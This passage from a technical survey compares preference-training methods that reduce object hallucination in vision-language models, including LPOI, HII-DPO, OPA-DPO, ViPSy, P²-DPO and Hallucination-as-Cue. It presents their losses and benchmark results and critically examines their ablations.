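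Comparing images is also open to a theoretical objection. In the derivation of DPO, the constant $Z(v,x)$ cancels because both answers have the same image and question. With two images it doesn't cancel, and mDPO's loss leaves out the remainder, $\beta\log\big(Z(v,x)/Z(v^-,x)\big)$. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, found that a loss that compares only images scored 1.97 points below ordinary DPO on one dataset and 0.56 below on another, averaged over five benchmarks. The missing constant may not fully explain these gaps, because the two losses also teach the model different things. In the same study, mDPO, which combines both comparisons, scored higher than DPO alone (61.6 against 60.3 on the first dataset).

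### LPOI: hiding an object by degrees

A random crop may or may not remove the object that the answer is about. Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) instead choose the object and hide it gradually in *LPOI* (Listwise Preference Optimization via Interpolating between Images).

1. A small object detector, Grounding-DINO-Tiny, looks for objects named in the first sentence of the preferred answer, then in the question, then in the rest of the answer.
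2. The method covers the chosen object's bounding box (the rectangle around it) and draws a red circle there to attract the model's attention.
3. Idefics2-8B, another vision-language model, checks the covered image. If the preferred answer still fits, the method tries a different object.
4. The method then makes a series of $L$ images. In image $k$, it covers a share $(k-1)/(L-1)$ of the box, starting from the side nearest the edge of the picture.

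With five images, the covered shares are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The model learns to make the preferred answer most probable for the intact image $v_1$ and less probable at each step after it. If $S_k=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_k,x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v_k,x)\big)$, the listwise loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}=-\log\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L}e^{S_j}}$$

The first factor is the probability that the intact image ranks above all the others, the second that the next image ranks above those after it, and so on. For $L=2$ this is exactly mDPO's image comparison. At the start of training all the $S_k$ are zero, so the loss is $\log L!$, or 4.79 for five images. LPOI adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss and mDPO's anchor term.

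The series gives the model several amounts of visual corruption for the same answer, whereas APASI used one injection rate per training run. However, an answer doesn't become steadily less true as the corruption increases. An answer that says a jacket is red is just as true when a quarter of the jacket is covered. The loss limits the harm by fixing only the order of the images and not how much the answer's score drops between them, but it still lowers the score of an answer that remains correct.

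Pesaran zadeh and colleagues retrained the DPO and mDPO models on the same 10,000 examples for comparison. CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i are from Object HalBench, and Hal is the share of AMBER descriptions that mention an object absent from the image.

| | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | MMHal | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.7 | 26.1 | 2.02 | 31.9 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 42.3 | 23.2 | 2.00 | 33.7 | 53.2 |
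| mDPO | 30.7 | 16.0 | 2.40 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| LPOI | 24.3 | 14.6 | 2.40 | 26.4 | 51.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.62 | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.48 | 8.1 | 37.4 |
| mDPO | 7.3 | 5.4 | 2.80 | 6.2 | 37.7 |
| LPOI | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.88 | 5.7 | 36.4 |

For LLaVA, LPOI clearly reduces hallucination without lowering coverage. Its lead over mDPO is 6.4 points on CHAIR-s but only about one point on AMBER. The lead is larger for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, at 24.3 against 33.3 on CHAIR-s and 22.3 against 25.0 on AMBER. Idefics2 hallucinated little to begin with, and the difference between 6.3 and 5.3 per cent on Object HalBench is three of 300 descriptions.

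That matters for the ablations, which all used Idefics2. CHAIR-s was 7.3 with lists of three images, 6.7 with four and 5.3 with five, and Pesaran zadeh and colleagues conclude that longer lists help. But in a separate test, a model trained with three-image lists on half as much data reached 5.7. The two three-image runs differ by 1.6 points, almost as much as the 2.0 points between three images and five, so the evidence for longer lists is weak. MMHal scores barely changed with list length (2.86, 2.86 and 2.88). Longer lists also take more time to train. One pass through 5,000 examples took 6.2 hours with five images, compared with 4.0 hours for mDPO. When each method had 20 hours of computing time, LPOI still scored higher than mDPO on MMHal, 2.81 against 2.71.

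The ablations don't compare covering the key object with covering some other region. The closest test removed the check by Idefics2, so some covered images may still have supported the answer. CHAIR-s rose from 5.3 to 6.0, a difference of two answers, and MMHal hardly changed. There is also no run with only an intact and a fully covered image, which would separate the effect of choosing the object from that of covering it by degrees. The three-image version did about as well as mDPO's random crops, with the same CHAIR-s, a slightly better MMHal score and a slightly worse AMBER score. So on Idefics2 there is little evidence that hiding the right object matters by itself.

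Ranking images without text pairs did not improve the model's MMHal score. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues removed the ordinary DPO loss, the score was 2.56, compared with 2.62 for the untrained model and 2.74 for the full method in the same test. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' result for image comparison alone.

### HII-DPO: scenes without the expected object

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, hide an object in an image that the rest of the scene suggests, such as the sink in a kitchen or the train on a railway, and train the model to describe the edited image correctly. HII stands for hallucination-inducing image.

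To make one, the method runs GroundingDINO on a photograph to find objects from COCO's 80 categories. It blacks out one kind of object, runs the detector again, and repeats until the detector no longer finds any. The model to be trained then writes ten descriptions of the edited image. If at least five mention the hidden object, the image goes into the training set. The selected images therefore depend on which hidden objects each model tends to mention.

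The model also writes both answers in each training pair, one sentence at a time. GroundingDINO looks for every object that a candidate sentence mentions, and if it can't find one of them in the edited image, the sentence counts as hallucinated. Each pair consists of two continuations of the same opening. The preferred continuation, $y_w$, mentions only objects that the detector found, while the rejected one, $y_l$, mentions at least one object that it didn't find. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the edited image $v^-$ in place of $v$. Both continuations are conditioned on the same image, so $Z$ cancels. In principle the model could again learn from the text alone, but the sentence that the language prior favors is now usually the wrong one.

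Yang and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The odds that a model reports a sink are the prior odds for that kind of scene multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence. Suppose the prior odds in a kitchen are 20 to 1, and the edited image is five times as likely if there is no sink. The model will still report a sink with odds of 4 to 1. Training can correct this by strengthening the evidence or weakening the prior, but a weaker prior also makes the model less likely to report a real sink that is hard to see.

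The training images came from 8,000 photographs in Visual Genome. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s fell by 92 per cent, from 52.7 to 4.0. On AMBER, the share of its descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.5 to 13.5 per cent, a 62 per cent reduction. The model largely kept its general ability. Its MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 33.8, and its score on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, fell from 78.5 to 77.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, improved from 15.0 to 2.8 on CHAIR-s, but its MM-Vet score fell from 72.0 to 69.8.

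Vocabulary may partly explain the gap between the two benchmarks. HII-DPO hides objects from COCO's 80 categories and recognises them with a synonym list based on CHAIR's. Object HalBench scores answers with CHAIR, while AMBER covers 337 kinds of object.

Yang and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage for HII-DPO, so some of its improvement could come from mentioning less. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four other preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and all four named fewer real objects than the original. For three of them, making the original model stop earlier reproduced between 58 and 86 per cent of the improvement in CHAIR-i on COCO images. This is much less of a concern for mDPO and LPOI on LLaVA, because their coverage held steady.

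In the ablations, training on whole answers instead of single sentences gave a CHAIR-s of 12.5. Blacking out the object only once, without checking whether any of it remained, gave 9.2. CHAIR-s was 4.0 with the detector's confidence threshold at 0.35, but 7.2 at 0.25, where the detector accepts more false labels, and 9.3 at 0.45, where fewer images qualify. Using four different description prompts instead of three lowered CHAIR-s further, to 2.9, but MM-Vet fell from 33.8 to 33.2.

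### Targeted and untargeted edits

The best test of targeting hid randomly chosen objects instead of the selected ones and left the rest of HII-DPO unchanged. The table also includes SENTINEL, an earlier method that trains on similar sentence pairs without hiding objects. MOH (Masked-Object-Hallucination) is a benchmark of about 800 images that Yang and colleagues made from different photographs with the same editing procedure. The two MOH columns give the share of answers in which the model claims the hidden object is there.

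| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-s | AMBER Hal | MOH, yes-or-no | MOH, descriptions | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| mDPO (random crops) | 30.7 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 53.2 | – |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 38.3 | 38.8 | 32.6 |
| Random object hidden | 9.3 | 15.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 32.8 |
| Expected object hidden (HII-DPO) | 4.0 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 18.8 | 33.8 |
| SENTINEL with an image comparison | 1.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 32.2 |

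Hiding a random object achieved 89 per cent of HII-DPO's reduction in CHAIR-s. SENTINEL did slightly better than random hiding on CHAIR-s and AMBER, which suggests that most of the benefit on ordinary photographs comes from the detector-checked sentence pairs. Hiding the expected object instead of a random one makes a much larger difference on MOH, where the tests contain the same kind of trap as the training data.

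The last row combines the two ways of using an edited image. It shows what happened when mDPO's comparison between the intact and edited photographs was added to SENTINEL. Hallucination fell further than with any other method in the table, but all four measures of general ability were lower than with SENTINEL alone, including VQAv2 (77.0, down from 78.4). Yang and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute this decline to the loss penalising true statements. If the answer is "a woman stands at a stove beside a sink" and the edit hides only the sink, the loss makes the whole answer less probable, including the parts about the woman and the stove. They note that models trained this way tend to become brief and cautious, so the low hallucination rates may partly reflect shorter answers.

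Deng and colleagues compared targeted and broader image changes across six training methods. One dataset paired each photograph with a new synthetic image. In the other, an image-editing model altered a single detail of the photograph, such as an object's color. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 94.7, compared with 72.9 for the synthetic images. The edited data improved all six methods on both models tested, but only by 0.08 to 1.23 points on the average of five benchmarks. Ordinary DPO, which never compares the same answer under two images, gained 1.11 points on one of the models. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the answers, which Deng and colleagues rewrote to match the edits.

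Studies of simpler damage have less consistent results. *CHiP* (2025) reports that noise and cropping work better than rotation, and concludes that the damaged image should resemble the original. *MCM-DPO* (2025) draws the same conclusion for alt-text, the short descriptions that screen readers use, but in its tests an entirely black image beat a random crop on three of four measures of text quality. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that retrieving visually similar images worked worse than choosing several images with different content. Similarity alone is probably the wrong target, because a useful edit removes the evidence for a particular statement, and a similar-looking image may leave that evidence intact.

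### Detector errors and visible edits

Targeted edits can leave clues that let a model lower the loss without recognising the object. In LPOI, the answer should become less probable at the same rate as the covered area grows, so a model could rank the images by the size of the box. It could also learn that a red circle means the answer is suspect. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues found that the circle improved the results slightly (MMHal rose from 2.74 to 2.91) and drew attention to the covered area, but neither finding rules out these shortcuts.

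HII-DPO is less exposed to this problem because the black area is present for both sentences, but the model could still learn that a black area means an expected object is missing. In one published example, the edit blacks out most of a park scene. The untrained model's description includes a bench and a person that aren't there, while the trained model's describes a tree trunk against a "black background" that makes "a striking contrast". The trained model's description avoids the nonexistent objects but treats the edit as part of the scene. MOH can't detect whether a model has learned to associate black areas with missing objects, because every object in its questions is hidden. A model that answered "no" for every image with a black area would get a perfect score on the yes-or-no questions. Adding images with black boxes that cover nothing important, and questions about objects still in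 view, would test for this.

This shortcut can't explain the gains on Object HalBench and AMBER, where the photographs are intact. Detector errors could affect those results more. If GroundingDINO misses a real object, HII-DPO trains the model to avoid a true sentence. If it detects an object that isn't there, a hallucination can end up in the preferred sentence. HII-DPO uses the same detector to determine when an object is fully hidden and to check the sentences, so a mistake in the first step can recur in the second. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues estimate that the smaller version of the detector they used finds about 80 per cent of the key objects.

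Realistic editing avoids black boxes but introduces other errors. Deng and colleagues had a vision-language model check every edited image, and 91 per cent of attempts produced a usable example. They warn that the data may still contain editing artefacts and mistakes by the checking model.

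## Injected errors against the model's own errors

HII-DPO uses a detector to sort sentences that the model itself wrote, while POVID relies on errors written by GPT-4V. A common objection to injected errors is that a model learns little from answers it would rarely produce. The unlikely answer can be the rejected one, as in POVID, or the preferred one, which is often a correction by a person or a stronger model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this objection, mostly about preferred answers. Its method, OPA-DPO, corrects answers the model itself wrote.

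| Source of the pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Known difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection (POVID) | Reference answer | Edited by another model | Yes, if the added detail is false |
| Correction (OPA-DPO) | Edited by another model | The model's own | Yes, if the correction is right |
| Sampling (RLAIF-V) | The model's own | The model's own | Depends on a judge |

### Why an unlikely preferred answer is hard to learn

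Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. Their argument starts from the objective behind DPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the reference. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,x)}$$

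If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's stays positive, that answer's term grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never teach the model a preferred answer that is strictly off-policy.

Language models give every token some probability, so "never" is too strong. If an answer has a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference model, raising it to 1 per cent adds about 0.41 to the divergence, which is a penalty of 0.04 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Raising it to 50 per cent brings a penalty of about 2.3. The penalty therefore strongly discourages turning an unlikely answer into a common one, but it doesn't rule it out.

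The threshold is also hard to apply to whole answers. A 100-token caption whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability below $10^{-22}$, even if the model wrote it. The average log-probability per token is a better measure, and Yang and colleagues use it in their experiments.

Their second argument is more convincing because it holds for ordinary probabilities. As with APASI's easy pairs, a pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls as its margin grows. Suppose training raises a preferred answer's log-probability from −60 to −20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this adds 4 to the margin, and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.02. But the answer's probability is still about two in a billion. The pair nearly stops contributing to training long before the model is likely to write the answer.

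Neither argument applies in the same way to rejected answers. Making an already unlikely rejected answer even less likely adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. POVID's preferred answers come from LLaVA's own instruction data, so Yang and colleagues count them as on-policy. They object that POVID's injected errors don't come from the model, so training on them does little to reduce the hallucinations the model actually produces. This objection is plausible, but the KL argument doesn't support it.

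### OPA-DPO: correct the answer, then make it likely

OPA stands for on-policy alignment. The method has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions about images. It samples from its more probable tokens, so that its usual errors appear.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, scores every sentence for hallucination, and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
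3. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference and corrected answers makes both more probable.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model. The reference and corrected answers are the preferred ones, and LLaVA's original answers are the rejected ones.

In one example, GPT-4V replaced a potted plant with a vase with flowers but didn't change the sentence about a man playing a video game. Yang and colleagues marked hallucinations in GPT-4V's feedback on that image, so a corrected answer can still contain errors. They wanted the sentence scores to focus training on the errors, but the published weights are highest for sentences without hallucinations, which may be a misprint.

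OPA-DPO also corrupts images. Its loss includes mDPO's comparison between the intact image and a damaged copy, which OPA-DPO makes by masking 30 per cent of the pixels. When Yang and colleagues removed this comparison, the share of AMBER descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the image rose from 11.6 to 15.4 per cent. The model also got stuck repeating itself in 15.7 per cent of its descriptions, up from 0.6 per cent.

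The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR-s is from Object HalBench.

| | Examples | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4,800 | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO without fine-tuning | 4,800 | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

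OPA-DPO hallucinated the least, with less than a third of the data that POVID and RLAIF-V used. It also described less of each image, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model became somewhat conservative.

Without the fine-tuning step, the share of hallucinated answers on AMBER nearly doubled. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that preferred answers need to be on-policy, but the full method also had more training, and fine-tuning by itself removed a third of the hallucinated answers. If fine-tuning and DPO each removed a fixed share independently, together they would give 15.1 per cent on AMBER and 11.6 on Object HalBench. The actual results were 11.6 and 13.0, which is better than expected on AMBER and slightly worse on Object HalBench. The 13-billion-parameter model did better than expected on both (12.8 against 18.5, and 16.3 against 20.1). These results give the on-policy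 argument some support, but much less than the near doubling suggests.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far training moved the smaller model on 200 heavily corrected answers. The average divergence per token from the original model was 0.04 after DPO alone and 0.28 after fine-tuning alone. DPO after fine-tuning moved the model only 0.03 from the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning therefore accounted for most of the increase in the corrected answers' likelihood. It also used a learning rate 20 times that of OPA-DPO's preference stage, so the KL penalty may not be the main reason DPO moved the model so little.

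Both versions in the ablation use LLaVA's own answers as the rejected answers, so the comparison tests only the preferred answers. It can't show whether injected errors make poor rejected answers.

### ViPSy: both answers from the model

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* extends the objection to both answers. It calls both injection and correction "intervention-based", because in each an outside editor determines part of the text and moves it away from what the model would write. It also criticises ordinary sampling, because the model's own answer may follow the language prior instead of the image. Its method, ViPSy, gives the model a hint about the image before sampling.

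To produce the hint, LLaVA-1.5 captions a photograph eight times, and an image generator draws a picture from each caption. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model, lists what each drawing has in common with the photograph. If LLaVA invented a chair, the chair may appear in the drawing but not in the photograph, so Qwen should leave it off the list. The hint is a merged list of the shared details.

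LLaVA then describes the photograph eight more times with the hint in its prompt, and the larger model picks the best- and worst-grounded descriptions. It is instructed to choose a worst description that is plausible but unsupported, rather than just short or generic. DPO training uses about 7,000 of these pairs, with the original photograph and question but without the hint. The pairs are not strictly on-policy, because LLaVA might be less likely to write the same descriptions without the hint.

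The paper does not quantify how far its own pairs or injected pairs are from the model's distribution. The closest evidence comes from having other models write the descriptions without changing how the hints are made.

| Who wrote both answers | CHAIR-s | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
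| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 24.3 |

Preference pairs from other models still helped, but much less than LLaVA's own. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because five repeated runs of the standard method had standard deviations of only 0.5 on CHAIR-s and 1.5 on AMBER. However, the stronger models probably make fewer mistakes, so even their worst descriptions may contain few errors to reject. Using another model's pairs also changes the preferred and rejected answers together. In addition, none of the models inserted an error into a correct caption.

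Without the hint, CHAIR-s was 7.6 and the AMBER score was 19.7, so most of the improvement on CHAIR-s came from sampling LLaVA's own answers and having the larger model choose between them.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* also compares ViPSy with two injection methods, POVID and HALVA (which replaces phrases in correct descriptions). ViPSy's CHAIR-s was 4.0, compared with 31.6 for POVID and 41.3 for HALVA. POVID used 17,000 examples and HALVA 21,500, both more than ViPSy, so the amount of data can't explain ViPSy's lead. But ViPSy used a newer annotator, and its training also updated the vision encoder, which may have helped however the pairs were made.

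The size of the gap is also uncertain, and the two papers' results differ on how much injected errors help. POVID lowered CHAIR-s by about 20 points in this comparison but by only 5 in Yang and colleagues' test, although both papers used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Object HalBench. In both papers, POVID did much worse on this benchmark than OPA-DPO but better than HA-DPO, although both of those methods use the model's own errors.

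ViPSy didn't harm general ability. LLaVA's score on MMStar rose from 33.4 to 35.4. ViPSy's benefits were smaller on newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of hallucinated answers on AMBER fell from 26.4 to 23.3 per cent. The paper doesn't report coverage on AMBER, so some of the reduction could come from less detailed answers.

### P²-DPO: the model's own answers to damaged images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *P²-DPO* (P² stands for "perceptual processing") that the two responses in an injected or corrected pair differ only in their text, which gives the model little reason to use the image. Their method makes one kind of pair to fix cases where the model attends to the right part of an image but still answers wrongly, and another to fix cases where slight noise causes an error.

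For focused perception, the model's attention map determines which region to crop. The model generates the preferred answer from the original image and the enlarged region, and the rejected answer from a copy of the image with that region partly erased. DPO then compares the two answers using only the original image.

For visual robustness, the rejected answer comes from an image with added Gaussian noise. The preferred answer comes from the clean image, with a mild form of visual contrastive decoding to strengthen the image's influence on the answer. Here the DPO loss uses the noisy image for both answers, so the model learns to give the better answer despite the noise.

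P²-DPO therefore still depends on corrupted inputs, but uses them to elicit the model's own errors. POVID added noise for a similar purpose, but P²-DPO has the model write complete answers instead of predicting each word separately.

A "calibration" loss further encourages the model to use the selected region. If $v^+$ is the image with the added crop and $v^-$ the image with the region erased, the loss is

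$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v^+,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v^-,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid v^+,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid v^-,x)}\right)$$

The second term contains only the frozen reference model, so training can't change it. The model can lower the loss only by making the preferred answer more probable with the crop than with the erased region. The fixed term determines how large this gap must be before the gradient becomes small. As with mDPO, the loss can penalise parts of an answer that are still true of the damaged image.

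Zhang and colleagues used RLHF-V's images and questions but not its human corrections, so their results can be compared with those of ordinary DPO on the corrections. The last two rows of the table come from their ablation.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | MMHal | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85.1 | 1.97 | 36.4 |
| Human corrections, ordinary DPO | 86.4 | 2.08 | 34.5 |
| P²-DPO | 87.4 | 2.43 | 26.7 |
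| P²-DPO, ablation baseline | 87.4 | 2.43 | 29.3 |
| Without the calibration loss | 86.2 | 2.33 | 33.1 |

The full method's AMBER score is 29.3 in the ablation instead of 26.7, and the difference is unexplained. With either score, P²-DPO loses most of its lead on AMBER when the calibration loss is removed. Training on the model's own pairs is then only 1.4 points better than training on human corrections, and slightly worse on POPE, though it keeps most of its lead on MMHal. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter less here than the calibration loss, which compares images. Both kinds of pair were also necessary, since training on either kind alone left the AMBER score at about 34.

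Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how far the pairs were from the base model, using "implicit preference strength". The average was −58.5 for RLHF-V's human corrections, 12.4 for the focus pairs and 45.6 for the robustness pairs. They interpret a large negative value as a gap that makes learning difficult. But the measure seems to reflect how strongly the base model already favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. Two answers that the model is very unlikely to give could therefore score close to zero, and a positive score could mean that the model already ranks the pair correctly and has less to learn from it.

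### When both answers share the hallucination

Defenders of injected errors can reply that sampling both answers from the model doesn't guarantee a useful difference between them. Yang and colleagues themselves make this point about RLAIF-V, which samples this way. If both answers mention the same absent object, preferring one to the other does little to discourage that hallucination.

The problem is worst for the model's most persistent errors. If it invents a chair in 90 per cent of its descriptions of a dining room, two independent descriptions would both include the chair 81 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent of pairs would have one description with the chair and one without. Eight descriptions would still all include it 43 per cent of the time. ViPSy's results suggest that more samples help. Its average AMBER score over five runs fell from 13.2 with two descriptions per image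 to 9.7 with eight.

An injected error provides a contrast even if the model makes the same mistake every time, as long as the preferred answer is correct. The researchers also know exactly what they changed, whereas ViPSy depends on its judge to find the difference. P²-DPO uses no judge during training and relies on the assumption that the answer from the better image is the better answer.

Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption using the language model Qwen3-Max and RLHF-V's human answers. Qwen3-Max flagged 510 of their pairs because the preferred answer was poor or scored lower than the rejected one. Their automatic filter, which relies on the model's probabilities, removed 236 of these, leaving 274 among the 5,446 training pairs, or about 5 per cent. Qwen3-Max did not flag pairs whose answers both scored 2 or both scored 3, so the number of pairs whose answers shared a hallucination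 could be higher.

The reliability of injection depends on checking that the added detail is false. GPT-4V receives the image when it writes POVID's errors, but APASI's model doesn't. APASI still partly addresses the on-policy objection, because the model being trained writes the false sentence. Correcting the model's own answer gives a pair in which the difference is known and the rejected answer is likely under the model, but the preferred answer is less likely. OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step is meant to make the preferred answer more likely.

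### Comparisons that change only the rejected answer

To test the objection to injected errors, researchers would need to keep the images, preferred answers and loss the same and change only the source of the rejected answers. OPA-DPO's ablation changes the preferred answers' probability, ViPSy's swap changes both answers, and P²-DPO's experiments include no injected errors.

The rankings of published methods are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute RLAIF-V's lead over injection and correction to its on-policy pairs, but RLAIF-V also used a different annotator and repeated rounds of training. They also list Silkie, which was trained on 80,000 preference examples but started from Qwen-VL-Chat, so its scores can't be compared directly with LLaVA's.

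Earlier experiments come closer to a controlled test. Amirloo and colleagues used the same images for both kinds of error and found that using GPT-4V's errors worked about as well on MMHal as using new errors that the model generated during training with most of the image hidden. In POVID's ablation, GPT-4V's errors worked better than noise-triggered ones. In both studies, the model made its errors while seeing a damaged image, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes when it sees the whole picture. Neither study shows a clear advantage for using the model's own errors as rejected answers. The evidence that pairs should be on-policy is stronger for preferred answers, and for pairs in which both answers come from the same source.

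## Rewarding answers given without the image: Hallucination-as-Cue

GRPO has no rejected answers, so an answer with invented details earns a reward as long as its final result is right. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They removed information that the training problems depend on, so the model had to make it up, and still rewarded correct final answers. They call this approach Hallucination-as-Cue and intended it as a way to find out what reinforcement learning teaches a vision-language model, not as a remedy for hallucination.

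### How the training works

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model with each of three corruptions:

1. A blank picture takes the place of every training image, while the text stays intact.
2. A random image from the same dataset takes the place of each original, so the text and the picture don't match.
3. A set of rules deletes the conditions and the question from the text. If the rules fail, only an instruction such as "answer the question step by step" remains.

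NoisyRollout mixed mildly distorted images with clean ones, whereas Hallucination-as-Cue corrupts every example. The third corruption leaves the image unchanged, and many geometry figures show side lengths and mark the unknown quantity, so some of these problems remain solvable.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, using the training problems in Geometry3K for most experiments. They also tried blank images with MMR1-V0, which has 7,000 visual mathematics problems, and with CLEVR, which asks about simple objects in computer-generated scenes. Each run made 15 passes through the data and sampled five answers per question.

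They tested each model on intact and corrupted problems to see whether it had become better at mathematics or only at guessing from corrupted inputs. They also used the four mathematics benchmarks from the NoisyRollout experiments: MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and WeMath.

### What a lucky answer teaches

Suppose the model answers a geometry question five times with a blank image, and one answer happens to be right. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are

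$$\hat A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-0.2}{0.4}=2,\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.2}{0.4}=-0.5$$

Training therefore also reinforces any side length the model invented while reaching the right answer. If all five answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group.

Lucky answers are fairly common. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.7 per cent of Geometry3K problems with blank images. If all problems were equally hard, $1-0.903^5$, or about 40 per cent, of groups of five answers would include at least one right answer. For the smaller model, which solved 7.6 per cent, the share would be 33 per cent. Both shares are lower if some problems are harder than others. For example, if the larger model's right answers all came from problems it solves half the time, only about 19 per cent of groups would include one.

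The calculation covers only the reward for a correct answer, but the model is also rewarded for following the required format. Five wrong answers can therefore earn different rewards if only some follow the format, and such a group teaches the model only the format.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that penalising the wrong answers prevents excessive hallucination. The advantages give little support for this when all five answers contain the same hallucination. If each begins by describing a triangle that isn't in the blank image, that description receives an advantage of 2 once and −0.5 four times, which adds up to zero. Training then doesn't directly encourage or discourage such descriptions.

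### Results on intact images

The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks, with intact images and text, after training on Geometry3K.

| Training inputs | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Intact | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Stripped text | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Every corrupted version improved on the untrained model. Corrupted training gave the smaller model about half the gain of normal training, and it gave the larger model nearly the same gain as normal training or slightly more.

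Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from hallucinated answers. Their larger model did benefit more relative to normal training, partly because normal training helped it less (2.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the smaller model). In absolute terms, training with blank images added 2.3 points to the larger model's average and 2.5 to the smaller one's. Accuracy on Geometry3K problems with blank images supports the conclusion better, rising from 9.7 to 14.1 per cent for the larger model and from 7.6 to 10.4 for the smaller one.

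The most surprising result is that training on random images beat training on the correct ones, but the average difference was only 0.7 points. Random images did better by 2.3 points on MathVerse and 1.4 on MathVista, and slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error ranges. Liu and colleagues had trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K with plain GRPO, and their results average 54.0 on the same four benchmarks. Their settings differed, but the comparison shows how easily a gap of this size can arise. The results support the claim that corrupted training came close to normal training at this model size, but they don't support a ranking of the four versions.

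The other two datasets gave a similar pattern:

| Training data | 3B, intact | 3B, blank | 7B, intact | 7B, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 44.74 | 42.25 | 53.52 | 53.15 |
| MMR1-V0 | 48.23 | 46.78 | 55.31 | 54.79 |
| CLEVR | 43.24 | 42.24 | 51.93 | 52.37 |

Both models did better after training on MMR1-V0 with blank images than on Geometry3K with its images intact. MMR1-V0 is more than three times as large, so the amount of training may have mattered more than the images.

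The CLEVR result is the hardest to explain as learning mathematics from text. A question about the color of a cube has little to do with geometry, and it contains almost nothing to reason from once the image is blank. Yet training on CLEVR with blank images raised the smaller model's average by 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 points with the real images. The training probably brought out a way of answering that the model already had.

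### Which problems improved

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models rely more on what they expect from text, but their tests with blank images don't clearly show this. Without the images, each model they tested this way lost between 40 and 43 per cent of its average accuracy, whether it was untrained, trained normally or trained on blank Geometry3K images. So training on blank images didn't teach the models to ignore images, and normal training didn't make them noticeably more dependent on images.

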